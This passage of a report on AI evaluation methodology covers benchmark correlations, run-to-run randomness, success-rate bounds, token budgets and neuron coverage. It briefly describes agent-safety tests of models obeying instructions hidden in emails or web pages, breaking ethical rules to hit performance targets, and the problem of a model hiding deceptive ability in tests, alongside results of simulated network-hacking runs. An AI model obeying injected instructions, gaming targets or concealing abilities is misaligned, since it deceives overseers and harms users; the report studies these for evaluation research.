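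For six tests, the effective dimension would be 6 if they produced six components with equal shares, and 1 if one component accounted for everything.

Sha and Zhao applied this to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that scored 4,576 models on six benchmarks, and found an effective dimension of 1.7. They describe this as roughly two axes of measurement, but the largest component alone accounts for 75.6% of the variation. One dominant ability and several minor ones would give about the same figure. If the other five components shared the remainder equally, each would account for 4.88%, and the effective dimension would be 1 / (0.756² + 5 × 0.0488²), or about 1.7.

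The names of tests are a poor guide to how much they overlap. One benchmark in Sha and Zhao's collection lists 20 categories of function calling, in which a model has to operate other software, but its effective dimension is only 1.5. BigCodeBench has a single label, practical coding, but an effective dimension of 29, although only eight or nine of its components are distinguishable from chance. A battery that lists many domains may therefore measure fewer or more separate abilities than the list suggests.

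Even when tests have a low effective dimension, they are not interchangeable for an individual model. The model that ranks first on the Open LLM Leaderboard when all six scores count equally ranks only 441st on MATH, one of the six.

### Why unrelated tests correlate

A general factor can make two tests correlate even if they share no specific skill. Suppose a virology test and a hacking test each correlate at 0.9 with general ability, and the other influences on the two scores are unrelated. The tests then correlate at 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. More capable models tend to do better on both, even though knowing about viruses doesn't help with hacking.

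This correlation shrinks when the models are of similar ability. In the example, general ability accounts for 0.81 of the variance in each score and other influences account for 0.19. Suppose that in a group of leading models, the variance due to general ability is only a tenth as large, or 0.081, while the other influences vary as much as before. The correlation then falls to 0.081 / (0.081 + 0.19), or about 0.30, even though the tests are the same.

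Evaluators making threshold decisions are usually in this second situation. They already know that a leading model is more capable than a small one from two years ago, and need to know whether it has passed a particular level in virology or hacking. A correlation calculated over hundreds of models of all sizes overstates how well a leading model's score on one test would predict whether it has passed that level on the other.

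Choosing different models can reverse the correlation between two tests. Across all 4,576 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, MATH and a reasoning test called MuSR correlate at about 0.50. Among a selected group of 188, Sha and Zhao found a correlation of −0.64. They attribute the difference to model size, because larger models tend to do better on both tests, which hides the opposite pattern found among the 188.

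The reversal matters to anyone who wants to replace two scores with one. If two tests correlate at r, an equally weighted average of their standardised scores correlates with each of them at √((1 + r) / 2). When r is 0.50, this is 0.87, so the average represents both tests fairly well. When r is −0.64, it is only 0.42, and Sha and Zhao prove that no other positive weights can do better for both tests at once.

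General ability is still useful for ruling out danger in a model that is much weaker overall than models evaluators already understand well. Anthropic reasoned this way when it assessed Claude Sonnet 5 against Claude Mythos 5. The inference is less safe for a model that its developer has trained heavily in one field. Extra training in biology could raise a model's virology score but barely change its mathematics and coding scores, or any virology prediction based on them.

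### Tests of ability and tests of conduct

Almost all the evidence so far comes from tests of ability, which measure how well a model can do something. Tests of conduct measure what a model does when it could act otherwise, such as whether it refuses a harmful request. Conduct scores don't necessarily rise with general ability, and researchers have found them much harder to predict from one another.

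BenchPress offers little evidence on either kind of safety test. About half of its 133 benchmarks cover mathematics, coding and agent tasks, and none covers biological or chemical weapons. The closest to a dangerous-capability evaluation is CyberGym, which has 1,507 tasks based on known flaws in real software. CyberGym is near the mathematics and web-search end of the weaker factor, so a prediction based on general ability alone would miss some of the differences between models' scores.

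The table also includes a composite safety score from a collection called OLMES. For each benchmark, Zeng and Papailiopoulos found the other benchmark whose scores followed it most closely. The typical best match had a correlation of 0.97. The OLMES safety score had the weakest best match, a correlation of 0.62 with a coding test.

The contrast is real but probably smaller than it looks, because some pairs of benchmarks have only five models in common. With five models, two unrelated tests will correlate at 0.88 or more, positively or negatively, about one time in twenty, so a search through a hundred other benchmarks could easily find such a match by chance. A test of professional work and a test of web search correlate at 0.99 across five models, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn against concluding that one skill predicts the other.

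Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison of safety tests in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by what their designers intended to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge, bias or refusal. They dropped eight benchmarks that gave unreliable rankings, then compared how the remaining 48 ranked the models.

Tests of reasoning correlated about as strongly with tests of knowledge as with one another, which fits the idea of a general factor. By contrast, tests of refusal, bias and recognising unsafe content often had correlations close to zero or negative, even with tests of the same kind. An evaluator therefore could not safely replace one refusal test with another just because they have the same purpose.

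In the data, models that did better on refusal tests tended to do worse on over-refusal tests, which check whether a model wrongly turns down harmless requests. A model that refused everything would score perfectly on refusal and fail over-refusal completely. Developers decide how to balance the two when they train a model, so its general ability alone doesn't determine that balance.

Some safety tests measure ability. BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, gives a model a description of an ambiguous situation and a question that the description doesn't answer. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlates more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. A model may pick the stereotyped answer because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

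Their collection also includes the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which they grouped with two tests of conduct under "unsafe behavior". They found a strong negative correlation between scores in this group and scores on tests of ability. This is unsurprising for WMDP, because a model that knows more about weapons counts as less safe.

The researchers then tried to predict whether each model would get each question right. For every pair of benchmarks, they compared predictions that gave a model one ability score for both with predictions that gave it a separate score for each. The table shows how much the separate scores helped, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction:

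| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain from separate scores |
|---|---|
| Two tests of ability | 0.012 |
| One test of ability and one of unsafe behaviour | 0.016 |
| One test of refusal and one of over-refusal | 0.062 |

A single ability score therefore works almost as well for an ability test paired with one from WMDP's group as for two ability tests. This suggests that weapons knowledge closely follows general ability, but the average covers the whole group, and WMDP itself could be an exception. Desai and colleagues also note that they did not remove the effect of the general factor, so their results don't show whether anything more specific connects the tests.

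Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, the researchers found that scores on two benchmarks correlated more strongly if another AI model graded the answers to both. Sharing this grading method predicted the correlation better than sharing a subject did. The same may be true of dangerous-capability batteries, which mix several formats. If two multiple-choice biology tests correlate strongly, the shared format may be part of the reason.

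### Four tests of how agents behave

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve models on four tests of conduct. AgentHarm measures whether a model carries out harmful tasks a user requests. AgentDojo and InjecAgent measure whether it obeys malicious instructions hidden in emails, web pages or other material it reads while working. ODCV-Bench measures whether it breaks ethical or legal rules to meet a performance target.

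The researchers measured how far the four rankings agreed with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical and 0 when there is no overall agreement. For the 11 models with complete results, W was 0.10. Four random rankings would agree at least this well 94% of the time, and would give a W of 0.25 on average. The observed value is lower because some of the rankings partly oppose each other. Here are the scores of three models, from 0 to 1, with higher scores being less safe:

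| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.67 |

Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo, so nobody could have predicted all three results from a single safety ranking.

However, the W of 0.10 is weaker evidence than it looks. Ten of the 11 models scored zero on InjecAgent, and the other failed one case in 50, so that test hardly ranked them. On AgentHarm, ten of the 11 scored between 0.04 and 0.20, with 50 tasks each, and some of those differences are probably due to chance. The reversals in the table are too large to explain this way, but 11 models are too few to establish how different kinds of conduct are related in general.

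Ability can also affect the results of conduct tests. AgentDojo counts an agent as compromised only if it carries out a hidden instruction, so a weak model may look safe merely because it cannot complete the attack. Li and colleagues describe the three models with the maximum score as highly capable agents that follow every instruction, including the hidden ones.

Dangerous-capability evaluations mostly test ability, so disagreements among conduct tests are not good evidence that scores on these evaluations are unpredictable. Results from ordinary ability tests are more relevant, though very few of them concern dangerous skills.

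The two kinds of test can still overlap. If a model refuses half the questions on a virology test, its score reflects its conduct as well as its knowledge, which is one reason developers also test versions without safeguards. Tests of whether a model can deceive its developers or undermine their control need particular care, because a model that behaves honestly in such a test may lack the ability to deceive anyone, or may have the ability and not use it.

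### From a predicted score to a threshold decision

Even for tests of ability, a prediction error that matters little when ranking models can matter a lot when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. Suppose a developer will require stronger safeguards for any model that scores over 60 on a hacking test. To save money, an evaluator predicts the score from other tests and gets 55.4, which is 4.6 points below the threshold. Can the evaluator skip the hacking test?

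If the median error is 4.6 points, half of all true scores lie more than 4.6 points from their predictions. If errors in both directions are equally common, a quarter of true scores are more than 4.6 points above their predictions. An evaluator who clears models with predicted scores 4.6 points below the threshold would therefore be wrong about roughly one in four of them.

A lower predicted score reduces the risk, but slowly. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also calculated prediction intervals, which are ranges meant to contain the true score a given percentage of the time. Their 90% intervals are about 27 points wide. One true score in ten falls outside, so if errors are symmetric, one in twenty is more than 13.5 points above the prediction. Applying the same reasoning to their 80% and 95% intervals gives the rest of this table:

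| Predicted score | Distance below a threshold of 60 | Chance that the true score is over the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 55.4 | 4.6 | 1 in 4 |
| 50.2 | 9.8 | 1 in 10 |
| 46.5 | 13.5 | 1 in 20 |
| 42.3 | 17.7 | 1 in 40 |

If the errors followed a normal distribution with the same median size, a distance of about 13.4 points would reduce the risk to 1 in 40. BenchPress needs 17.7 points because its large errors are more common than in a normal distribution. The median doesn't show how common large errors are, and these are the errors most likely to cause a dangerous capability to be missed.

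Small risks also add up when evaluators use the same method repeatedly. If they skip the test for 20 models that each have an independent 1-in-20 chance of being over the threshold, there is a 64% chance that at least one is over it. With a true implication, evaluators could skip the test for any number of models without missing one that is over the threshold.

Evaluators could use only the predictions that are likely to be accurate. Zeng and Papailiopoulos built a tool that estimates how reliable each prediction is, based on how much prediction methods disagree and how much data the table contains on similar models and benchmarks. For the 20% of predictions that the tool rated most reliable, the median error was 1.8 points. A prediction 1.8 points below the threshold would still be wrong about one time in four, but fewer predictions would fall that close to the threshold.

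A new dangerous-capability evaluation is unlikely to qualify, because few models have taken it. When the researchers varied the number of known scores on 23 well-covered benchmarks, the typical 80% interval was 23 points wide with 20 known scores per benchmark and 32 points wide with only five. With five scores, even a prediction 16 points below the threshold would leave about a one-in-ten chance that the model was over it.

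## What random variation does to implied results

Evaluators cannot take even a measured score at face value, because a model that solves a task today may fail it tomorrow. In one test, *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of agents that build web software, ran the same model twice on the same 980 tasks. The model passed 113 of them (11.5%) in only one of the two runs. Success on such tasks is a matter of probability, which changes what a result on one evaluation implies about another.

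### Why the same model gives different results

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step, it calculates a probability for every possible token, and the software usually draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token, so identical runs should give identical text. But computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware and on which other requests they are processing. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the software takes.

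*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured random variation on 500 tasks in which an agent has to fix a reported bug. It tested 12 combinations of model, supporting software and temperature, running each ten times. The best and worst runs of each combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the temperature to 0 did not remove the differences.

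In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the model's first 93 tokens were identical. One run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run looked in a single file, put its fix in the wrong place and failed. The second searched a whole folder and succeeded. Each step an agent takes depends on everything before it, so a small early difference can grow into a different strategy.

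Tools, graders and budgets add further variation. A website may respond slowly in one run, an AI grader may mark the same answer differently, and a run may hit its token limit just before the model would have finished. Resetting the environment does not remove all of this variation. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) restored its software to the same state before every run, yet one model scored 0.80 on an expenses task in its first run and 0.10 in its third. Steady scores also don't prove that a model behaved the same way each time, because a fixed set of checks can give the same score to runs that took very different routes (*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, 2026).

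### Flaky tests in software

Programmers have a similar problem with flaky tests, which can pass or fail without any change to the code. For example, a test that requires the delivery program to respond within a tenth of a second may fail whenever the computer is busy, even though the program is correct. Shi (2020), in *Improving Regression Testing Efficiency and Reliability via Test-Suite Transformations*, cites a report that flaky tests once caused 73,000 of the 1.6 million test failures at Google each day.

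Software engineers generally treat flakiness as a defect in the test. Facebook's *Probabilistic Flakiness* (2020) describes how the company estimates the probability that each test fails when it could have passed. If a test becomes flakier, Facebook asks its owner to repair it, and stops using it to check code changes if nobody does. The company's engineers don't expect to eliminate flakiness, however. They found some in all of their large tests, and with some testing software, even the simplest possible test failed at random about 10% of the time.

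Flakiness also affects coverage. *A Survey of Flaky Tests* (Parry, Kapfhammer and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment on 30 Java projects in which 22% of statements were covered in some runs but not in others. The same suite may therefore be adequate in one run and inadequate in the next. A tester who deletes a test because another covers the same line may later find that the remaining test reaches that line only some of the time. Subsumption still holds, because any run that covers every branch also covers every statement.

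Evaluators should not copy the usual remedies for flaky tests. Google, for example, lets developers mark a test as flaky so that it reports a failure only after failing three times in a row. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, a solved task is the equivalent of a failed software test. Under the same rule, a model that solves a task 30% of the time would register a success in only 2.7% of cases (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3), even though an attacker may need it to succeed only once.

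Skipping tests is also less risky when the failures are mostly noise. Zhao (2018), in *Comparing Module- and Class-Level Regression Test Selection in Continuous Integration*, replayed past builds of 22 Java projects and found that selection tools skipped many tests that would have failed. Almost all of these were flaky tests, so skipping them mainly spared developers false alarms. By contrast, if a model breaks into a server one time in five, those break-ins are real. The variation comes from the model as well as the test, and evaluators have to measure it because they cannot fix it.

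### Implication between success rates

To measure it, evaluators can replace pass or fail with a success rate. Let p(E) be the probability that a model solves evaluation E in one attempt under fixed conditions, and p(H) the same for the harder evaluation H. "H implies E" then becomes:

p(H) ≤ p(E) for every model

The earlier version, in which a model either succeeds or fails, is the special case where every probability is 0 or 1.

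Return to the example in which E is breaking into one server and H is taking over a network of twenty machines. Suppose a model solves E with probability 0.3 and H with probability 0.2, so the inequality holds for this model. If evaluators run each evaluation once, independently, the possible results are:

| | Solves H | Fails H |
|---|---|---|
| Solves E | 6% | 24% |
| Fails E | 14% | 56% |

The model solves H and fails E 14% of the time, even though the inequality holds. One such result therefore no longer refutes an implication. AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite. With only a few runs per task, chance alone would produce some of these reversals.

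The greater danger is skipping H after one failure on E. This model fails E 70% of the time, and an evaluator who then skipped H would not discover that the model can take over the network in about one of every five attempts. The evaluator can safely infer a limit on the model's success rate on H. If p(H) ≤ p(E), and repeated runs show that the model solves E at most 3% of the time, then it also solves H at most 3% of the time.

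Random variation can't make an implied result wrong if both results come from the same run. AISI's simulated attack The Last Ones has 32 steps, and any run that completes all 32 has completed the first 16. The implied result can be wrong if the results come from separate runs. If a model finishes the attack 30% of the time and gets halfway 60% of the time, there is a 12% chance that it will finish in one run and then not reach halfway in the next.

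Both success rates must also be measured with the same number of attempts allowed. *CT0* (2026) notes that OpenAI has scored capture-the-flag exercises by "pass@12 over 16 rollouts", which means running the model 16 times and estimating the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. A task that the model solves in one of the 16 runs scores 0.75, because a random selection of 12 runs has a 75% chance of including the successful one. Its single-attempt score would be about 0.06. In the server example, allowing 12 attempts at H but only one at E would give success rates of 93% and 30%, which reverses the order.

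Chance could explain the exception in OpenAI's Cyber Range results, where only one of three models passed the Leaked Token scenario. If all three had a 5% chance of solving it per attempt, each would have a 56% chance of passing with 16 attempts, and exactly one of the three would pass about a third of the time.

### What a series of failures can rule out

If a model solves a task with probability p, the chance that it fails n independent attempts in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Evaluators who see n failures and no successes can look for the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Any higher rate would have produced so many failures less than 5% of the time, so they can rule it out at 95% confidence. The limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n):

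| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

*Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) gives the same rule and warns that an estimate of zero does not prove that the true rate is zero. Software testing has the same problem. Parry and colleagues cite a study that was still finding new flaky tests after running test suites 10,000 times.

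The same reasoning works for an unbroken series of successes. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two models took over the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs, which rules out a success rate below about 78%. That rate applies only to the test conditions, in which the model had no safeguards, faced no security team and had a head start because of a setup error.

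Mixed results are harder to interpret. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 3 of 10. The 95% confidence intervals are about 3% to 56% for GPT-5.5 and 7% to 65% for Mythos Preview, so these runs cannot show which model is better at the task.

These limits assume that the attempts are independent and the success rate is constant. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, separates tests that vary only by chance from tests whose results depend on what happened earlier. If one attempt leaves a stolen password on the simulated network, the next attempt is easier and the formula no longer applies. Böhme proposes restoring the program and its whole environment before each run.

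Böhme also notes that statistical guarantees cover only the faults a checker can recognise. If a grader notices just 80% of a model's real successes, then after 100 recorded failures the model's success rate could plausibly be as high as 3.7%, instead of 3%.

### Rare successes and repeated attempts

A low success rate doesn't necessarily mean a low risk. Suppose a model can carry out a certain attack 2% of the time. An evaluator who runs the test ten times has an 82% chance of seeing no successes, but someone who makes 100 independent attempts has an 87% chance of at least one (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87).

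The attempts may also be cheap. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a run limited to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, so 100 attempts would cost about $1,000. The security company Irregular suggests measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Here it would be about $500.

Not every attacker can use repeated attempts this way. A company may notice the first failed attack and block the rest. The attacker also has to recognise which attempt worked. This is easy when the goal is to get into a server, but someone with 100 virus protocols, two of which are correct, would have to test them in a laboratory.

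The calculation must also use the success rate for the particular task, not an average over many tasks. In the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, the agent DeepSWE-preview solved an average of 34.4% of tasks per run. If every task had that same success rate, the agent would have solved 88% of them at least once in five attempts, but it solved only 52.9%. It also solved 15.5% of the tasks in all five attempts, compared with the 0.5% that equal rates would give. The agent solved some tasks almost every time and others almost never, so extra attempts helped less than the average suggests.

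Extra attempts can help more when successes are spread over many tasks. On the hard problems in *ORAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of business planning tasks, one agent solved 13.7% per run and 32.4% at least once in three runs. If the agent had the same chance of solving every problem, the three-run figure would be about 36%. An evaluator who ran each problem once would have missed more than half of the problems that the agent could solve within three attempts.

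With enough users, even much rarer successes matter. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model may give only safe answers in a small trial and still reveal dangerous information when it handles billions of requests. The paper's method estimates how likely each test question is to produce a dangerous answer, then uses the highest of these probabilities to forecast what will happen with more questions. It worked for up to about a thousand times as many questions as the researchers had tested. Tools that stop an evaluation early need similar care with rare successes, and AISI designed its own to collect more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%.

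### Chains of near-certain implications

Like subsumption, the inequality between success rates can be chained. If p(A) ≤ p(B) and p(B) ≤ p(C) for every model, then p(A) ≤ p(C) for every model. But evaluators often know only that most models that pass one evaluation also pass another, and this weaker relation can't be chained. Even if most models that pass A also pass B, and most that pass B also pass C, most models that pass A may still fail C.

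Suppose evaluators know each model's true ability, so that chance plays no part. Ten models pass evaluation A, and nine of them also pass B. Altogether, 90 models pass B, and 81 of those pass C. Each link therefore holds for 90% of models. But the results could look like this:

| Number of models | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | pass | pass | fail |
| 1 | pass | fail | fail |
| 81 | fail | pass | pass |

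No model that passes A passes C. This could happen if A tests for browser exploits, B tests general hacking and C tests whether a model can deceive employees. The nine models might be specialists trained heavily on exploits, while the 81 are general-purpose models. An evaluator who concluded from the chain that all ten models that passed A have the skill C tests would be wrong about all of them.

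The problem is that the second 90% describes all the models that pass B, and few of those pass A. Of the ten models that pass A, one fails B and may fail C too. The other nine could all be among the models that pass B but fail C, so it's possible that all ten fail C.

The chain works better when the groups are of similar size. If 80 models pass A and 72 of them pass B, and 90 models pass B and 81 of them pass C, then at most 8 + 9 = 17 of the 80 can fail C, so at least 79% of the models that pass A must pass C. Evaluators usually want to reason from a hard evaluation that few models pass to an easier one that many pass, so they are more likely to be in the first situation and need to check the link from A to C directly.

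### When a duplicate is worth keeping

Running an AI evaluation a second time adds information because the result may differ, whereas rerunning a software test adds none if the program always behaves the same way. Averaging n independent runs divides the typical random error by the square root of n, so four runs halve it and 100 runs reduce it to a tenth.

Averaging scores over repeated runs can greatly reduce the effect of random variation. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports an experiment on scientific prediction tasks in which differences between agent set-ups explained only 46.1% of the variation in scores. The other 53.9% was variation between runs of the same set-up. By the standard formula, the share due to real differences would rise to about 81% if scores were averaged over five runs of each set-up, and to about 90% with ten.

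How many runs evaluators need depends on the size of the difference they want to detect. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with typical variation, detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine runs per agent and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36. These numbers of runs give an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. A single run may be enough to detect a ten-point improvement.

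A near-duplicate evaluation can help in the same way. Suppose two hacking exercises are so similar that any model has the same chance of solving either. If a model fails each ten times, evaluators have 20 failures and can rule out success rates above 14%. If they had deleted one exercise and still run the other only ten times, they could have ruled out only rates above 26%. Yet the method Zeng and Papailiopoulos use to fill in missing scores would probably mark one exercise as easy to predict, and so as a candidate for deletion.

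More runs of one exercise would reduce the random error just as well, and might cost less than maintaining two. A near-duplicate has the advantage of different details. If one exercise depends on an obscure command that the model doesn't know, ten more runs may all fail for the same reason, while the second exercise might reveal the ability. Neither approach corrects a fault that affects every run, such as a grader that rejects valid answers or a token limit that is too low.

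### How the budget changes the success rate

A model's success rate depends on its token budget. AISI measures the length of cyber task, in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. For leading models, this was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. Progress over the past year also looked about 60% faster at the larger budget. Evaluators who use a small fixed budget can therefore underestimate what agents can do and how quickly they are improving.

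McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, looked at where extra tokens help. They gave six models much larger budgets on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, running each task five times under each of two feedback conditions:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
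| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Gains on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro were small partly because the usual token budgets were already large. That doesn't explain the results on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, where scores barely moved even with hundreds of times as many tokens. On a separate set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models tested were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens, so their scores are only lower bounds on their abilities.

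AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running an exploit to see whether it succeeds. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that agents solved more capture-the-flag tasks when they could spend more money, but did not improve meaningfully on a benchmark that involved investigating attacks from security logs. On that benchmark, they often spent the extra money on more searches after missing the key clue.

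An implication can hold at one budget and fail at another, because a larger budget raises scores on some evaluations more than on others. AISI gives the example of a model that solves 5% of cyber tasks with 2 million tokens and might solve 30% with 50 million. Suppose H is these cyber tasks and E is a security quiz on which the model scores 20% at any budget. With 2 million tokens, p(H) is below p(E), as the implication requires. AISI found that success on its cyber tasks rises by about the same amount each time the budget doubles. At that pace, p(H) would exceed p(E) beyond about 14 million tokens.

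More runs cannot make up for a token budget that is too small. If a task takes at least 30 million tokens, a model limited to 2 million will fail all 100 attempts, and the 3% limit will be correct only for that budget. McFadyen and colleagues also found that splitting a fixed budget into several shorter attempts helped most on question sets and least on tasks in a persistent environment, such as hacking exercises. Evaluators therefore need many long runs to rule out a capability. At $10 a run, 100 runs of each of the 71 capture-the-flag tasks would cost $71,000 per model.

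## Missing threats, weak elicitation and new models

Even evaluators who completed all those runs would learn only how a model does on the tasks in their battery. Programmers can measure branch coverage because a tool can list every branch in a program and mark the ones the tests ran. Nobody has such a list of the ways a model could cause harm, so evaluators can't say what share of them a battery covers.

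A program's list is also imperfect, since it can include branches that no input reaches and does not require a test of the order of exactly 50 that exposes the delivery program's fault. But the program fixes the list, so two testers who use the same tool will get the same figure. A list of threats depends on who writes it. It is more likely to be too short than too long, and reading it does not show what is missing.

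### Splitting threats into steps

Evaluators can try to build a list by dividing each threat into steps, then count how many of those steps the battery tests. Gekker and colleagues divide one threat into steps in their example of software developers who attack the critical infrastructure where they work. They leave out outside research on the target because an employee already knows the site. An outside attacker would add steps to the list, and a battery that had covered every step would no longer cover them all. They also note that an official in a country without nuclear plants can ignore nuclear scenarios. Both choices are sensible, but another evaluator could choose differently and get a different coverage figure for the same battery.

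Evaluators also choose how much to count as one step. Gekker and colleagues point out that finding software flaws could count as one capability or as several, one for each type of flaw. Suppose a battery tests four steps of a five-step attack, including finding flaws, which it tests with only one type of flaw. Its coverage is 80%. If the evaluator instead lists six types of flaw as separate steps, the attack has ten steps and the same tests cover four of them, so coverage falls to 40%.

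Gekker and colleagues think it is often infeasible to define every threat in advance and impractical to test every meaningfully different flaw. They leave open how many similar challenges a model must fail before evaluators can conclude that it would fail the rest. Even the code's style or irrelevant information in the task can noticeably change a model's success rate.

Some threats may not occur to anyone. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a language model whose training data included genomes might spot biological threats that people miss. An evaluator who prunes tests by comparing them with a list of known threats could therefore delete the only test that happens to cover an unknown one. A tester who prunes by branch coverage can lose the order of 50 in the same way.

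### Counting neurons instead of threats

Researchers have also tried to take the list from the model itself. A neural network is made of simple units called neurons, each of which turns its inputs into an output called its activation. *DeepXplore* (2017), a system for testing neural networks, introduced neuron coverage. A neuron counts as covered if its activation exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) describes neuron coverage as a counterpart of statement coverage.

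For example, suppose a network has four neurons and a tester runs two tests:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Test B | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the tests cover the first three neurons, so coverage is 75%. It would be 100% with a threshold of 0.25 and 50% with 0.75. The network determines the number of neurons, but the tester chooses what counts as covering one. Statement coverage doesn't require this choice, because a statement either runs or doesn't.

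Full coverage can also be very easy to reach. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested several coverage criteria on language models. The researchers chose 5,000 inputs that BERT, an older model, classified correctly. With a threshold of 0.25, these inputs covered every neuron even though they revealed no errors.

They then checked whether coverage responds to errors. They added altered copies of the inputs to the original set, with either harmless changes that kept the model's answer the same or changes designed to make it wrong. In one example, misspelling "How" as "Htow" doesn't affect the answer, but misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" changes it. If coverage tracked errors, the error-causing copies should have raised it much more than the harmless ones did, but the average difference was only about 0.3 percentage points.

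The difference was larger for some models and criteria. For decoder-only models, the type behind most chatbots, neuron coverage with a threshold of 0.75 rose by 1.9 points with harmless changes and 4.1 with error-causing ones. But the added inputs raised coverage mostly because they were new, whether or not they caused errors. Coverage was better at detecting variety. When Ren and colleagues compared varied suites with suites of near-copies, the coverage criteria ranked them as expected in 44 of 56 cases.

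It is harder to tell whether coverage tracks faults in a network, because there is no faulty line of code. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) grouped similar misclassified images and counted each group as a fault. To check this approach, the researchers retrained two networks on most of the images in a group. This corrected about two-thirds of the group's remaining images but less than a third of the images in other groups, so the groups seem to correspond roughly to separate faults.

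The researchers then drew random test sets of five sizes, 60 of each, and compared the coverage of each set with the number of faults it revealed. Across four combinations of network and dataset, the 20 correlations for neuron coverage ranged from −0.22 to 0.29. Only two were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about one. A measure of how varied the images were, which did not use the tested network's neurons, did somewhat better, with correlations of 0.25 to 0.39.

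A stricter criterion may do no better. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) tried one on 200 test sets for an image network. Sets with higher coverage tended to contain a smaller share of adversarial inputs (correlation −0.54), which are inputs altered to fool the network. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) offers an explanation for earlier, more encouraging results. The testers were already searching for adversarial inputs, and that search, rather than the coverage, probably found the faults.

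*There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found that coverage criteria correlate with one another but have little relation to how well a network withstands adversarial inputs. High coverage on several criteria is therefore not much better evidence of robustness than high coverage on one. Similarly, if a battery's scores all rise together but none of its evaluations is close to the real threat, high scores on several evaluations could be little better evidence than a high score on one.

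For language models, *RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the list of neurons with a list of safety-related concepts extracted from a sample of harmful prompts. The new list is more relevant, but it depends on the harms that testers had already thought of.

### Why these criteria form no hierarchy

To prune tests by subsumption, a tester would also need to know which criteria subsume others. This is easy to tell in a few cases. For example, covering every neuron at a threshold of 0.75 subsumes covering every neuron at 0.25, since any activation above 0.75 is also above 0.25.

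Most criteria, however, have different requirements. For example, k-multisection coverage divides the range of activations that each neuron showed during training into k sections and requires a test in every section, while neuron boundary coverage requires tests that push each neuron above and below that range. Neither criterion subsumes the other, because a suite can cover every section without leaving the range, or leave the range at both ends without covering every section.

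Jinhan Kim and colleagues, in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, expect most pairs of neural-network criteria to turn out this way, though they don't offer a proof. They also identify a deeper difficulty, which is that activations vary continuously, whereas statements and branches are separate units that a tester can count. The designer of a criterion must therefore either divide the activations into regions at some arbitrary point or find a measure that needs no regions.

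Their review examines a 2023 criterion called NLC, which measures how widely activations are spread instead of using regions. If a single neuron has activations of 10 and −10 on two tests, the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is 100. Adding two tests with activations of 5 and −5 lowers the variance to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25) / 4, or 62.5. Running more tests has therefore reduced the coverage, which cannot happen with branch coverage.

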